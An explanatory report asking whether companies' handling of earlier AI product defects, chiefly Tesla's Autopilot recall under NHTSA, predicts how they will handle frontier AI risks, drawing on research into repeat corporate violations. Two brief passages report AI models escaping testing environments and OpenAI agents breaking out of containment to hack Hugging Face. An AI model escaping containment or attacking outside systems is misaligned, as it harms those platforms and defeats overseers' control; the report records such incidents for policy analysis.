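# Does a company's handling of earlier AI product defects predict how it will handle frontier AI risks?

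## What is being predicted, and from what

Several companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have also sold other AI products or share an owner with a company that has. Elon Musk controls both Tesla, a car maker that sells software that steers and brakes, and xAI, which develops the Grok models and has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Meta's software chooses what billions of people see on Facebook and Instagram. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the robotaxi operator Waymo. Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition. Regulators investigated some of these products, plaintiffs sued over others, and car makers recalled a few. The question is whether a company's response to such defects (its earlier record) predicts how it handles the risks of its frontier models (its frontier conduct).

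The question matters because outsiders have to decide how far to trust a lab's promises, many of which concern things that have not happened yet. A company may pledge to hold back any model that could help a novice build a biological weapon. Nobody can observe whether it keeps that pledge until it has such a model and a rival is about to release one. Direct evidence has begun to arrive. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. But that evidence covers only months, while the record of how Tesla or Meta handled earlier AI products covers a decade or more. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such record because they sold no comparable products before their language models.

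### Three kinds of earlier product

Driver-assistance systems steer and brake while a human keeps watching. Engineers call them Level 2, on a scale from no automation to full automation. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, such as robotaxis, which do all the driving, at least within set limits. Driver assistance typically fails when the software does not detect an obstacle, such as a stationary vehicle or a truck crossing the road, and the driver has stopped paying attention. Better software can make drivers less attentive, since a system that rarely errs gives them little reason to stay alert. A crash happens at a known time and place and usually leaves a police report.

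Recommendation systems choose which posts or videos each user sees, largely by predicting what will hold that user's attention. They can do harm without malfunctioning, because software built to maximize engagement will supply more distressing or compulsive material if that material holds attention. The harm builds up over months, other causes are always present, and the company holds most of the data that could show whether its system is responsible. Reducing engagement, the obvious remedy, also costs the company money.

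Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and reports a match when two lists are close enough. Its error rates can differ by skin color, sex and age, so a system with a low average error rate may still often misidentify people in one group, and a false match can lead to an innocent person's arrest. Companies have also built face databases from photographs without the consent of the people in them, and greater accuracy doesn't fix that.

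Frontier models share something with all three. Developers count on people to supervise the models, they hold most of the evidence about them, and they sell them to customers whose uses they cannot fully foresee. But the feared harms are larger. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the dangers that company policies most often address are models' help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

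### How a US vehicle defect investigation works

The car cases use files from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that investigates vehicle defects. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), its defects office screens more than 6,000 consumer complaints a month, along with the death, injury and warranty data that manufacturers must file. Staff rank each possible defect by how severe the hazard is and how often it has occurred.

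If the evidence looks sufficient, the office opens a preliminary evaluation. Investigators send the manufacturer an information request, a letter demanding technical documents and records of complaints and crashes. If they need more information, they upgrade the case to an engineering analysis, in which they can test components, inspect vehicles and ask other manufacturers the same questions. A panel of agency experts may then review the findings before NHTSA sends a letter requesting a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can formally find a defect and order a recall.

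It rarely gets that far, because most companies file a recall report first. A recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, together with a free remedy, which for software may be an over-the-air update. NHTSA calls a recall "influenced" if the company made it at the agency's urging, during or after an investigation. Even a recall without a formal investigation may not be spontaneous. NHTSA counted 966 recalls in 2019 but only 88 formal investigations, and explained that manufacturers often acted after informal discussions with its staff. The label "voluntary" is therefore weak evidence of how willing a company was to make a recall.

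The agency also opens recall queries to examine whether an earlier recall covered enough vehicles and whether its remedy was adequate. It opens audit queries to examine whether a company filed the required reports.

A long investigation is weak evidence that a company is slow, because NHTSA has often missed its own deadlines. The agency now aims to finish a preliminary evaluation or a recall query within eight months and an engineering analysis within 18, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. Its earlier targets were tighter, and the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2023) found that the defects office was not meeting its timeliness goals; 33 of the 35 investigations that the auditors sampled ran late, according to Motor1's *Feds Fault NHTSA on Deadline Failures*. A manufacturer must file its recall report within five working days of when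 it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect, whatever stage the investigation has reached.

Complaints and warranty claims are a poor way to learn about software, and in 2021 NHTSA added the Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, covers any crash on a public road in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. For driver assistance, the company must report within five days if someone died or went to a hospital, an air bag deployed, or the crash involved striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a tow-away also triggers the five-day report, and lesser crashes go into monthly reports. The duty to report begins when the company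 receives notice from any source, including a news story or lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. Late or untruthful reporting can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Earlier versions were stricter on timing. The original order required companies to file a first report on a serious crash within one day and a fuller one at ten days (NHTSA, 2021). Those deadlines still apply to the older crashes. They come up in an audit query that NHTSA opened in 2025, after noticing that Tesla had filed numerous reports months or more after the crashes. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla when it had first received notice of each crash and which system outages might have delayed its reports.

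Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields of a crash report confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative of what happened, which is often what an outsider most needs. The crash counts also do not rank companies by safety. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes simply because it learns of more, and that the agency does not collect the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates.

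### What frontier conduct consists of

Frontier models have no equivalent of a product recall. The evidence is mainly the documents that developers write themselves and what the developers then do.

The most important document is the safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development. OpenAI's framework, for example, rules out deploying a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and at "Critical" it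 requires safeguards even during development. All twelve also include provisions for revising them. A company can therefore loosen a threshold shortly before a model reaches it without technically breaking a promise, so outsiders have to follow the revisions as well as the text.

A model card, or system card, is released with a model and describes its tests and known risks. Incident reports describe what went wrong after release. Until recently, all of this depended on voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that the law did not require companies to make.

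California changed that with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the country and milder than a bill Newsom had vetoed the year before. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) justifies the law on the grounds that the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently and sufficiently. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and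 expected other major labs to cross it soon.

A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a transparency report, which can form part of a model card. It must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. A California Legislature analysis lists failure to follow one's own framework among the grounds for a fine, and O'Melveny puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. That is small relative to a large lab's revenue, but the legal duty to comply is new.

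The law leaves gaps in what outsiders can learn. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), incident reports are exempt from public records requests. The state will publish only anonymized summaries, once a year from 2027, so the public may never learn which company reported what. The law also defines incidents narrowly. For example, its loss-of-control category covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), the state said that the reporting threshold was not met when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

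New York's RAISE Act follows California closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties are up to $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

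The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission could fine their developers from August 2026. Companies may sign an accompanying Code of Practice to show compliance. The Code commits signatories to measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes that the US government, by contrast, does not regulate the development of frontier models.

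California may go further. On November 18, 2026, Newsom's administration recommended state-set standards, mandatory outside testing, wider incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. For now, state law sets no standard that a model must meet before release, as Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the logic of SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. That checking is still at an early stage, so the character of the company matters a good deal.

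### The five questions

The same five questions apply to every case, old product or new.

| Question | In an earlier product | In a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| How soon did the company act? | Time from the first crashes, complaints or internal warnings to a recall or redesign | Time from a worrying test result or incident to a safeguard, pause or withdrawal |
| What did it disclose unforced? | Defects and data it published before a regulator, court or leak exposed them | Test results and incidents it published beyond what the law requires |
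| Did the remedy work? | Crashes, complaints or error rates after the fix | Outside attempts to defeat the new safeguard, and whether the problem recurred |
| Were its public claims accurate? | Marketing and testimony set against internal documents and test data | Model cards and framework promises set against outside tests and later events |
| How did it treat regulators, courts and critics? | Answers to information requests, obedience to orders, treatment of researchers | Access for outside evaluators, answers to official inquiries, treatment of whistleblowers |

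The answers need to stay separate because a single grade would hide differences in how a company behaves. It can admit a defect promptly and then fix it badly, or fight its regulator in court while telling the public the truth. The baseline for the second question also changes over time. Publishing a safety framework was voluntary in 2024, but California now requires it of large developers, so it no longer counts as candor for them.

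The evidence is also uneven. For older products, it includes crash data, court exhibits and sometimes sworn testimony, much of it obtained years later from unwilling companies. For a frontier model, the main source is usually the developer. A lab may look better than a car maker partly because nobody has yet had the power to search its files.

### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that a company's conduct reflects lasting features of the company. The same leaders decide what counts as an acceptable risk in a car and in a chatbot. Pay and promotion reward launches or caution, staff learn what happens to colleagues who report bad news, and the resulting habits persist from one product to the next. If this is right, a company that played down crashes should also play down alarming test results, and companies under the same law should keep behaving differently from one another.

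The other expectation is that conduct reflects circumstances. Car makers face a regulator that can order a recall, while no US agency has had comparable power over a social media feed. Competition also differs. A lab that delays a model by three months may fall behind its rivals, a risk that a car maker rarely runs by delaying a software update. The kind of harm matters too. A company can settle with the victims of a crash and stay in business, but its managers may fear a catastrophe as much as anyone does, and so take frontier risks more seriously than they took complaints about a feed. Companies also respond to new law. SpaceX's stock market filing of May 2026 named SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as regulatory risks for xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). On this view, a company's conduct should vary with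 the rules it faces, and companies under the same rules should become more alike. A costly recall might even improve later conduct, in which case a bad record would predict better handling of frontier risks.

A company that behaved badly twice may have a bad culture, may have met weak enforcement both times, or some of each. It is seldom possible to separate these explanations using one company's history, because its leaders, its products and the law tend to change together. Doing so requires observing many companies over years and under different regulators.

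## What studies of repeat corporate violations show

Criminologists and accounting researchers have studied repeat corporate violations involving price-fixing, pollution, unsafe factories, bribery and false accounts, using the files of regulators, prosecutors and courts. *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers* (Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 such studies, each covering at least five years. None of the studies included AI developers, so any conclusion drawn from them about xAI or Meta rests on analogy.

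Most research on repeat corporate violations is about companies that repeat the same kind of violation, such as a manufacturer that is fined for one unguarded machine and later for another. There is less evidence on whether one kind of violation predicts a different kind under a different regulator, such as the same manufacturer misstating its profits. Expecting xAI to test its models carelessly because of how Tesla handled crashes is an inference of this second type, from one kind of conduct to another.

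### Repeating the same kind of violation

Companies often repeat violations, and a few companies commit most of the repeat violations. In their review, Kluin and colleagues cite several studies in which past violations predicted later ones. They also describe work by Simpson and colleagues (2025), who followed 3,385 large US companies from 1996 to 2013 and grouped them by the trend in their yearly counts of alleged fraud, bribery, pollution and anticompetitive conduct. Nearly 85 percent had no cases or almost none. Another 12.5 percent had occasional cases, and 2.9 percent had many, though the number fell over time.

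*Pinpointing Persistent Polluters* (Hunter, 2023) studied companies that the Environment Agency pursued for environmental offenses in England between 2000 and 2016. Of the 2,952 companies in the sample, 528 committed half of the 4,866 violations. Hunter used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a company changed its odds of a second offense. Utilities, large enterprises and new companies were more likely to reoffend, though a utility runs many sites, any of which can cause a spill. Whether a company had paid a fine for its first offense did not predict whether it would commit another. Every company in the sample had already offended, so the study cannot show how much a first offense raises a company's risk compared with having a clean record.

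Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, tracked 2,965 listed US manufacturers from 2000 to 2014 using records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Inspectors recorded 4,474 violations at 694 of these companies. OSHA calls a violation a repeat if the company breaks a clause it was cited for in the previous three years. The researchers estimated how each additional past violation changed a company's later violations per 10,000 employees, after adjusting for its size, profitability, industry and number of inspections.

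Each past violation was associated with 7 percent fewer repeat violations of the same clause, but 3 percent more violations of other clauses and 2 percent more violations overall. Repeat violations were rare, at 0.03 per 10,000 employees a year, compared with 1.1 for other violations. The most likely explanation is that companies fixed the fault that inspectors had cited but changed little else about their safety practices. The link between past and later violations was weaker at companies that had paid higher average fines, and at those with a voluntary safety certificate.

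These effects are small, and their cause is uncertain. A manufacturer with old plants would have more violations in every period, whether or not it learned anything from them. Fan and colleagues ran further checks for such unobserved differences and judged that the bias was not serious. The result is still a reason for caution in interpreting software recalls, because a company that patches the exact defect its regulator named has shown that it can respond to a regulator, but not that it looks for defects nobody has named yet.

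The answer can also depend on whether researchers compare companies with each other or follow each one over time. Simpson and Schell (2009), another study in the review, did both with 55 paper, oil and steel companies between 1990 and 2000. Companies with more past OSHA violations than others also had more later ones, but when the researchers followed the same companies over time, violations tended to decline afterwards. Both can be true because a company with a bad record may improve and still be worse than its competitors. For Meta, for example, one would want to know both how its record compares with those of similar companies and whether it has improved.

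Some companies change a great deal. *Longitudinal patterns of regulatory violations in chemical corporations* (Kluin, Blokland and colleagues, 2025) uses unusually good data on 567 Dutch companies that handle enough dangerous chemicals to fall under the European Union's rules on major accidents. Inspectors found 11,079 violations in 5,975 inspections between 2007 and 2021. About 94 percent of the companies had at least one violation. The worst 11 percent, with more than 40 each, accounted for a third of the total. They received no more than a fifth of the inspections, so heavier scrutiny cannot fully explain their share.

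More than three quarters of those heavy violators were improving. Another group of 36 companies had the second-lowest rate of violations in 2007 but the highest by 2021. A forecaster using only the early records would have wrongly trusted those 36 companies. A serious limitation of the data is that every violation counts the same, so an employee drinking coffee in a room with dangerous substances adds as much to a company's total as neglect that leads to a devastating fire.

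Industry may matter more than punishment. Simpson and Koper (1992) followed 38 US manufacturers that faced charges of serious antitrust violations between 1928 and 1981. They used event history analysis, which estimates how the risk of a new offense changes over time and with circumstances. They found some signs that guilty verdicts, and a change in the law that turned misdemeanors into felonies, reduced reoffending, but these results were not robust, and industry characteristics had a much stronger effect. According to Kluin and colleagues' summary of the study, the risk was higher in oil and automobiles, and the industry's economic condition seemed to matter in every sector. The sample is small and old, but it favors the view that conduct depends on circumstances, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about AI companies from the car industry.

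### How size and inspections create apparent repeat offenders

Repeat offenders are mostly large companies. In *The Cost of Doing Business*, Lund and Sarin (2020) examined US federal prosecutions of publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2018. After merging cases about the same misconduct, they counted 272 companies, 51 of which (19 percent) had been prosecuted more than once. These repeat offenders had average assets of $588 billion, compared with $58 billion for the others. That gap probably exaggerates the difference in size, because many of the repeat offenders were banks, which hold very large assets relative to their revenue. By revenue, the repeat offenders were about 2.4 times as large.

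Lund and Sarin suspect that fines are too small to deter repeat offenders. Their penalties averaged 0.22 percent of their assets, compared with 16.8 percent for one-time offenders. But Lund and Sarin concede that a large company has more opportunities to offend and may find its staff harder to police, and that prosecutors may pursue famous companies more eagerly. Any of these could make a large company a repeat offender even if it is no more careless than a small one.

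To see how strong this effect can be, suppose there are 100 large companies with 50 factories each and 100 small companies with five each. Inspectors visit a fifth of all factories every year, and each visit has a 10 percent chance of finding a violation, whatever happened before. A large company gets ten visits a year, so its chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. A small company gets one visit, so its chance is 10 percent.

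In the first year, inspectors find violations at about 65 large companies and 10 small ones. In the second year, they find new violations at about 43 of those 75, or nearly 60 percent, and at about 32 of the 125 companies with clean records, or roughly 25 percent. A past violation seems to more than double the risk, but every factory in the example is equally safe, and the violation is only a sign that the company is probably large.

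Follow-up inspections add to the problem. If inspectors make three extra visits to a small company in the year after a violation, the four visits give a 34 percent chance of finding another (1 − 0.9⁴), compared with 10 percent for a small company that gets the usual single visit. Kluin and colleagues note in their review that regulators who find serious violations do return to check whether the company has fixed them, and may uncover more while there.

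The usual correction is to divide violations by the number of factories, employees or inspections. In the example, every company then has a rate of 10 percent per visit, and none stands out as a repeat offender. In real data, the adjustment can reverse a finding. Simpson and colleagues (2007), also in the review, found that companies with more facilities had more environmental violations but a lower violation rate. Rates still leave out undetected violations, and detection also varies with company size. About 22 percent of OSHA inspections in 2019 followed a worker's complaint, according to Fan and colleagues, and a company with more workers has more people who might complain.

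Ranking AI companies by number of investigations would have the same faults. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft sell many products in many countries, and regulators watch them closely. Anthropic and OpenAI are younger and sell fewer products. A raw count would make these two look better even if all six companies were equally careful, and it is hard to say what the count should be divided by to correct for this.

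### From one kind of violation to another

Direct evidence on whether one kind of violation predicts another is scarce. Of the 33 studies reviewed by Kluin and colleagues, only Baucus and Near (1991) analyzed different offenses separately. They found that much the same conditions led to most kinds of offense, with some exceptions for antitrust. This suggests that companies that commit one kind of offense resemble those that commit another, but it doesn't show that one offense predicts another. Meester and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed old data on 1,415 violations of six types of law by 582 companies and found that the offenses in most industries were varied. However, they report scores by industry, and an industry's offenses can be varied even if each company in it commits only one kind. Kluin and colleagues conclude that there is "some (limited) evidence" that companies are generalists, meaning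 that they commit various kinds of offense.

Accounting research comes closer to the question by linking penalties in other areas to later restatements, which are corrections of published accounts because of error, fraud or misapplied rules. Across 6,297 listed US companies between 2000 and 2019, those penalized by a regulator other than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts, were 7.5 percentage points more likely to restate their accounts in some later year. The average probability was 22 percent. The difference was 8 points for environmental penalties alone and 5 for workplace-safety penalties. These figures come from comparing companies in the same industry with similar profitability, debt and age. The companies were not matched by size, so some of the difference may arise because larger companies attract more penalties and more scrutiny of their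 accounts. Before the matching, the correlation between a penalty and a later restatement was only 0.013.

Kedia and colleagues (2017) studied 4,621 US companies from 1994 to 2011 and found that violations of product-safety, antitrust, labor and environmental law predicted later financial fraud. Altamuro and colleagues (2022) linked failed factory inspections at US drug companies to financial restatements. But in Taiwan, Chang and colleagues (2021) found no link between weak controls over operations and restatements.

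One explanation for these links is a shared culture, since the same codes of conduct, audits and promotion rules apply in the factory and the finance department. Kedia and colleagues suggest that some companies develop a habit of pushing against whatever rules they face. A study of antitrust cases against 43 manufacturers offers a little support for this. Simpson and Koper (1997) found that offending fell after a company replaced its chief executive and was higher under chief executives with a background in finance or administration. The evidence from direct measures of culture is weaker. A meta-analysis by Pusch and Holtfreter (2021), cited by Kluin and colleagues, found that an ethical subculture was related to offending in simple comparisons, while company size remained a predictor after adjustment for other factors.

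Raghunandan (2019), in *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?*, proposed that misconduct comes from temporary incentives, such as the risk of missing an earnings target, rather than from bad culture. If culture were the cause, a company that deceives its investors should also break other laws in the years before and after, whereas a temporary incentive should make both kinds of misconduct appear and stop together. Raghunandan compared SEC enforcement actions and large shareholder settlements with a database of more than 350,000 penalties, mostly from federal regulators. Violations that save money immediately, such as underpaying workers or putting off maintenance, coincided with financial misconduct and did not tend to come before or after it. Violations with a longer payoff, such as Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions, began only after the financial misconduct had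 started.

If a company's violations cluster in time, that favors incentives over culture as the explanation, though not decisively. A lasting culture might cause violations only when the company is under pressure, and they would then cluster in time too.

Regulators also find some violations much sooner than others. According to Raghunandan, OSHA might conduct almost 40,000 investigations a year and the SEC around 1,000. An OSHA inspector needs to show only that a workplace is unsafe, while a securities case generally requires proof of intent. If a company underpays its workers and falsifies its accounts in the same year, the underpayment will almost always be discovered first. To an outsider, the underpayment would then seem to predict the false accounting, even though both happened at the same time.

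Slow detection may help explain the restatement figures. A company restates its accounts when someone discovers an error, sometimes years after the company made it. A pollution penalty in 2010 and a restatement in 2013 may therefore both reflect problems in 2009. The penalty is still a useful warning for investors, but the delay matters when judging an AI developer by its distant past. If culture explains the link, a ten-year-old record is informative as long as the same people run the company. If incentives and slow detection explain most of it, the current record is the useful one. For example, a car maker's failure to report crashes this year might be a warning about its owner's AI lab this year, because crashes come to light sooner than skipped safety tests.

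Raghunandan and Ruchti (2022) found that companies that had paid OSHA penalties in one state later had fewer violations in that state and more in others. Like the finding that manufacturers fix the cited clause and violate others, this is consistent with companies improving where they expect inspections. Frontier models have had few inspectors of any kind, so good behavior that a company learned under a strict car regulator may not carry over to them.

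### Whether settlements change later conduct

Companies under investigation often settle, and the settlement may require them to reform. In the best-studied version, the deferred prosecution agreement, a company accused of a crime avoids conviction by paying a penalty and promising changes, such as a new compliance program, for a probationary period. Prosecutors often require an independent monitor to report to them on the company's compliance. If the company breaks the agreement, prosecutors can still prosecute it. The alternative is usually a guilty plea, which gives the company a criminal record but generally leaves it to decide what to change.

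*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) compared deferred prosecutions with guilty pleas, counting agreements not to prosecute as deferred prosecutions. It followed US listed companies from 2003 to 2018 and compared each company's conduct before and after it settled its first prosecution. After deferred prosecutions, companies were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or an SEC action over their accounts. There was no similar decline after guilty pleas. But companies with deferred prosecutions became more likely to violate other federal, state and local regulations.

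Monitors may explain part of that pattern. Gallo and colleagues (2023), whose results Shirley reports, found that companies had fewer regulatory violations while a monitor was watching them and more after the monitor left. If technology companies behave the same way, a clean record during a supervised settlement is weak evidence of what they will do after the settlement expires.

Prosecutors choose which companies get which settlement and do not publish their reasons, so no statistical adjustment can fully correct the comparison. Larger companies are more likely to get deferred prosecution, and they may differ in other ways too. Shirley therefore describes the results as associations. A company may avoid a second prosecution because it has stopped committing crimes or because it has better lawyers.

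Other research on punishment is just as mixed. In the review, Harte (2011) found less illegal conduct after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, whereas Hunter and Simpson and colleagues (2007) found that sanctions made little difference to environmental reoffending. These findings don't settle whether Tesla, Meta or any other company learned a general lesson from being sued.

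### How far this carries over to AI developers

The studies suggest that a company that handled its earlier AI products worse than similar companies did is somewhat more likely to handle frontier risks badly. The increase might be roughly as large as in the restatement figures, where a penalty raised the risk of a restatement from 22 percent to 29 or 30 percent, and most penalized companies never restated their accounts in the years studied. A poor record is therefore a reason to ask a lab for more evidence, but it is far too weak a predictor to settle whether the lab will keep a particular promise.

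Applying these findings to frontier AI requires some extrapolation. The studies follow single companies, sometimes together with their subsidiaries. Waymo and Google DeepMind fit that design because Alphabet owns both. Tesla and xAI fit it poorly because they are separate companies under one man's control, so an effect that works through shared audits and promotion rules may not carry over from one to the other. The studies also cover breaches of binding law, while much frontier conduct has concerned voluntary commitments, which have fewer consequences when broken. Finally, the typical violation is frequent and fairly minor, and how a company handles such violations may be a poor guide to how it handles the risk of a rare catastrophe.

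The biggest gap is that nearly all the researchers recorded whether a violation occurred but not how the company responded, which is what the five questions are about. Those responses might plausibly predict later conduct better than the number of violations does, because they depend less on the company's size and on how many inspectors it gets, but these data cannot test this.

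## Tesla's Autopilot recall and whether the remedy worked

NHTSA's files describe in some detail how Tesla responded when the regulator found a fault in Autopilot. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. According to AgriNews (2023), Mercedes, Audi and Volvo already sold cars with roughly these capabilities when Tesla introduced Autopilot in 2015. Elon Musk said Autopilot could also change lanes on its own, but cautioned that drivers still had to pay attention. Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which handles city streets and traffic lights but requires the driver to watch constantly.

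### What investigators found

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on August 13, 2021, after eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer engaged. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022. By the end of August 2023, investigators had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the investigation, excludes 489 of these crashes because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was outside the investigation's scope for another reason.

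The other 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard. These included all 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people. In 145, the car lost traction, often on a wet road. In the remaining 111, the driver turned the wheel enough to cancel Autosteer, apparently without realizing it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering.

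NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, and for at least ten seconds in 19. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 475 feet in five seconds. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 incidents with braking data, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's own attention checks, which is strong evidence that the checks were too weak.

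NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' driver-assistance systems and called Tesla an industry outlier. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. Autopilot's response can discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it too much and did too little to keep them attentive, which led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes."

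### The recall and its five parts

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in meetings that began on October 16, 2023. Tesla decided on a recall on December 5 and filed it on December 12, the last day allowed under the rule that gives a manufacturer five working days to file after its decision. Recall 23V-838 covered 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car Tesla had sold in the United States.

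Tesla wrote in its recall report to NHTSA that, in certain circumstances, the "prominence and scope" of Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse." It added that it did not concur with the agency's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation. Tesla also listed nine warranty claims that might be related. That count is weak evidence of the size of the problem, because a driver who crashes has no reason to make a warranty claim about the software.

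The remedy was an over-the-air update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five parts:

- a setting that lets the driver start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk, and that makes a steering override cancel the cruise control along with Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably
- stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls, such as traffic lights, off the highway
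- closer monitoring of the driver just after Autopilot starts
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers whom the system has repeatedly forced out of it for inattention
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y

Tesla says Autosteer is meant for controlled-access highways, except when it works with a separate city-streets feature. The recall added checks on the use of Autosteer on other roads but did not block that use.

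### Why a 99 percent completion rate proves little

Tesla had updated 1,821,966 of the recalled cars by its first quarterly report, and 2,007,492, or 98.8 percent, by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Over-the-air updates make a high completion rate much easier to reach than in a mechanical recall, where owners have to bring their cars in and many never do.

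But the figure measures only whether cars received the update. A car that installs it still counts as remedied if it then hits a stopped fire engine while its driver looks at a phone. Installing a new airbag is better evidence that a defect is fixed, because the airbag works in much the same way whoever is driving. The Autopilot remedy works only if drivers behave differently after receiving it. They may look up sooner when a warning appears, or they may learn to satisfy the new checks as they did the old ones.

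To find out whether the remedy worked, one would compare crashes per mile on similar roads in cars with and without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for much of the necessary data, including separate figures for the weekly mileage with Autopilot on in each group of cars. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the changes on human participants and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the changes would prevent.

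### The recall query

Those requests were part of a recall query, RQ24009, which NHTSA opened on April 25, 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars, the agency's preliminary tests, and doubts about what Tesla had included in the recall as reasons for the query. By then investigators had identified 20 crashes in cars that already had the update.

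| Crash pattern | Before the recall | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost its grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver unknowingly canceled Autosteer | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of the three crash patterns barely changed after the update. If the update had nearly eliminated one pattern, such as the unnoticed loss of Autosteer, that pattern's share should have shrunk. But 20 crashes are too few to show whether that happened, and an update that reduced all three patterns equally would have left their shares unchanged.

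The lower crash count after the update isn't reliable evidence of an improvement. NHTSA counted 216 crashes of these three kinds in the last year of the original analysis, or about 17 a month, compared with four or five a month in updated cars between December 2023 and April 2024. But the later count was preliminary and probably missed crashes that Tesla reported late, the update reached the cars gradually, and neither count adjusts for mileage.

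When NHTSA's engineers tested the old and new software with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference in when the driver warnings began. This matters because a driver can cover the camera, and some of the recalled cars may not have one. The result does not apply to cars with a working, unobstructed camera.

NHTSA also questioned whether parts of the remedy would last. On cars already on the road, owners had to find the single-pull setting in a menu and turn it on, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving. Tesla offered the setting in response to the 111 crashes in which drivers had not noticed that Autosteer was off, but a driver who doesn't know about that danger has little reason to look for the setting. The agency also wanted to know why Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new monitoring that follows the start of Autopilot.

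Tesla left some fixes out of the recall and released them as ordinary updates. One was meant to reduce crashes in which cars hydroplaned, and another to reduce high-speed collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA had raised both problems with Tesla before the recall, and asked why the recall didn't include the fixes. Tesla may have had good engineering reasons to release them separately, but a recall, unlike an ordinary update, requires the company to notify owners and report its progress to NHTSA, and gives the agency a defined remedy to check.

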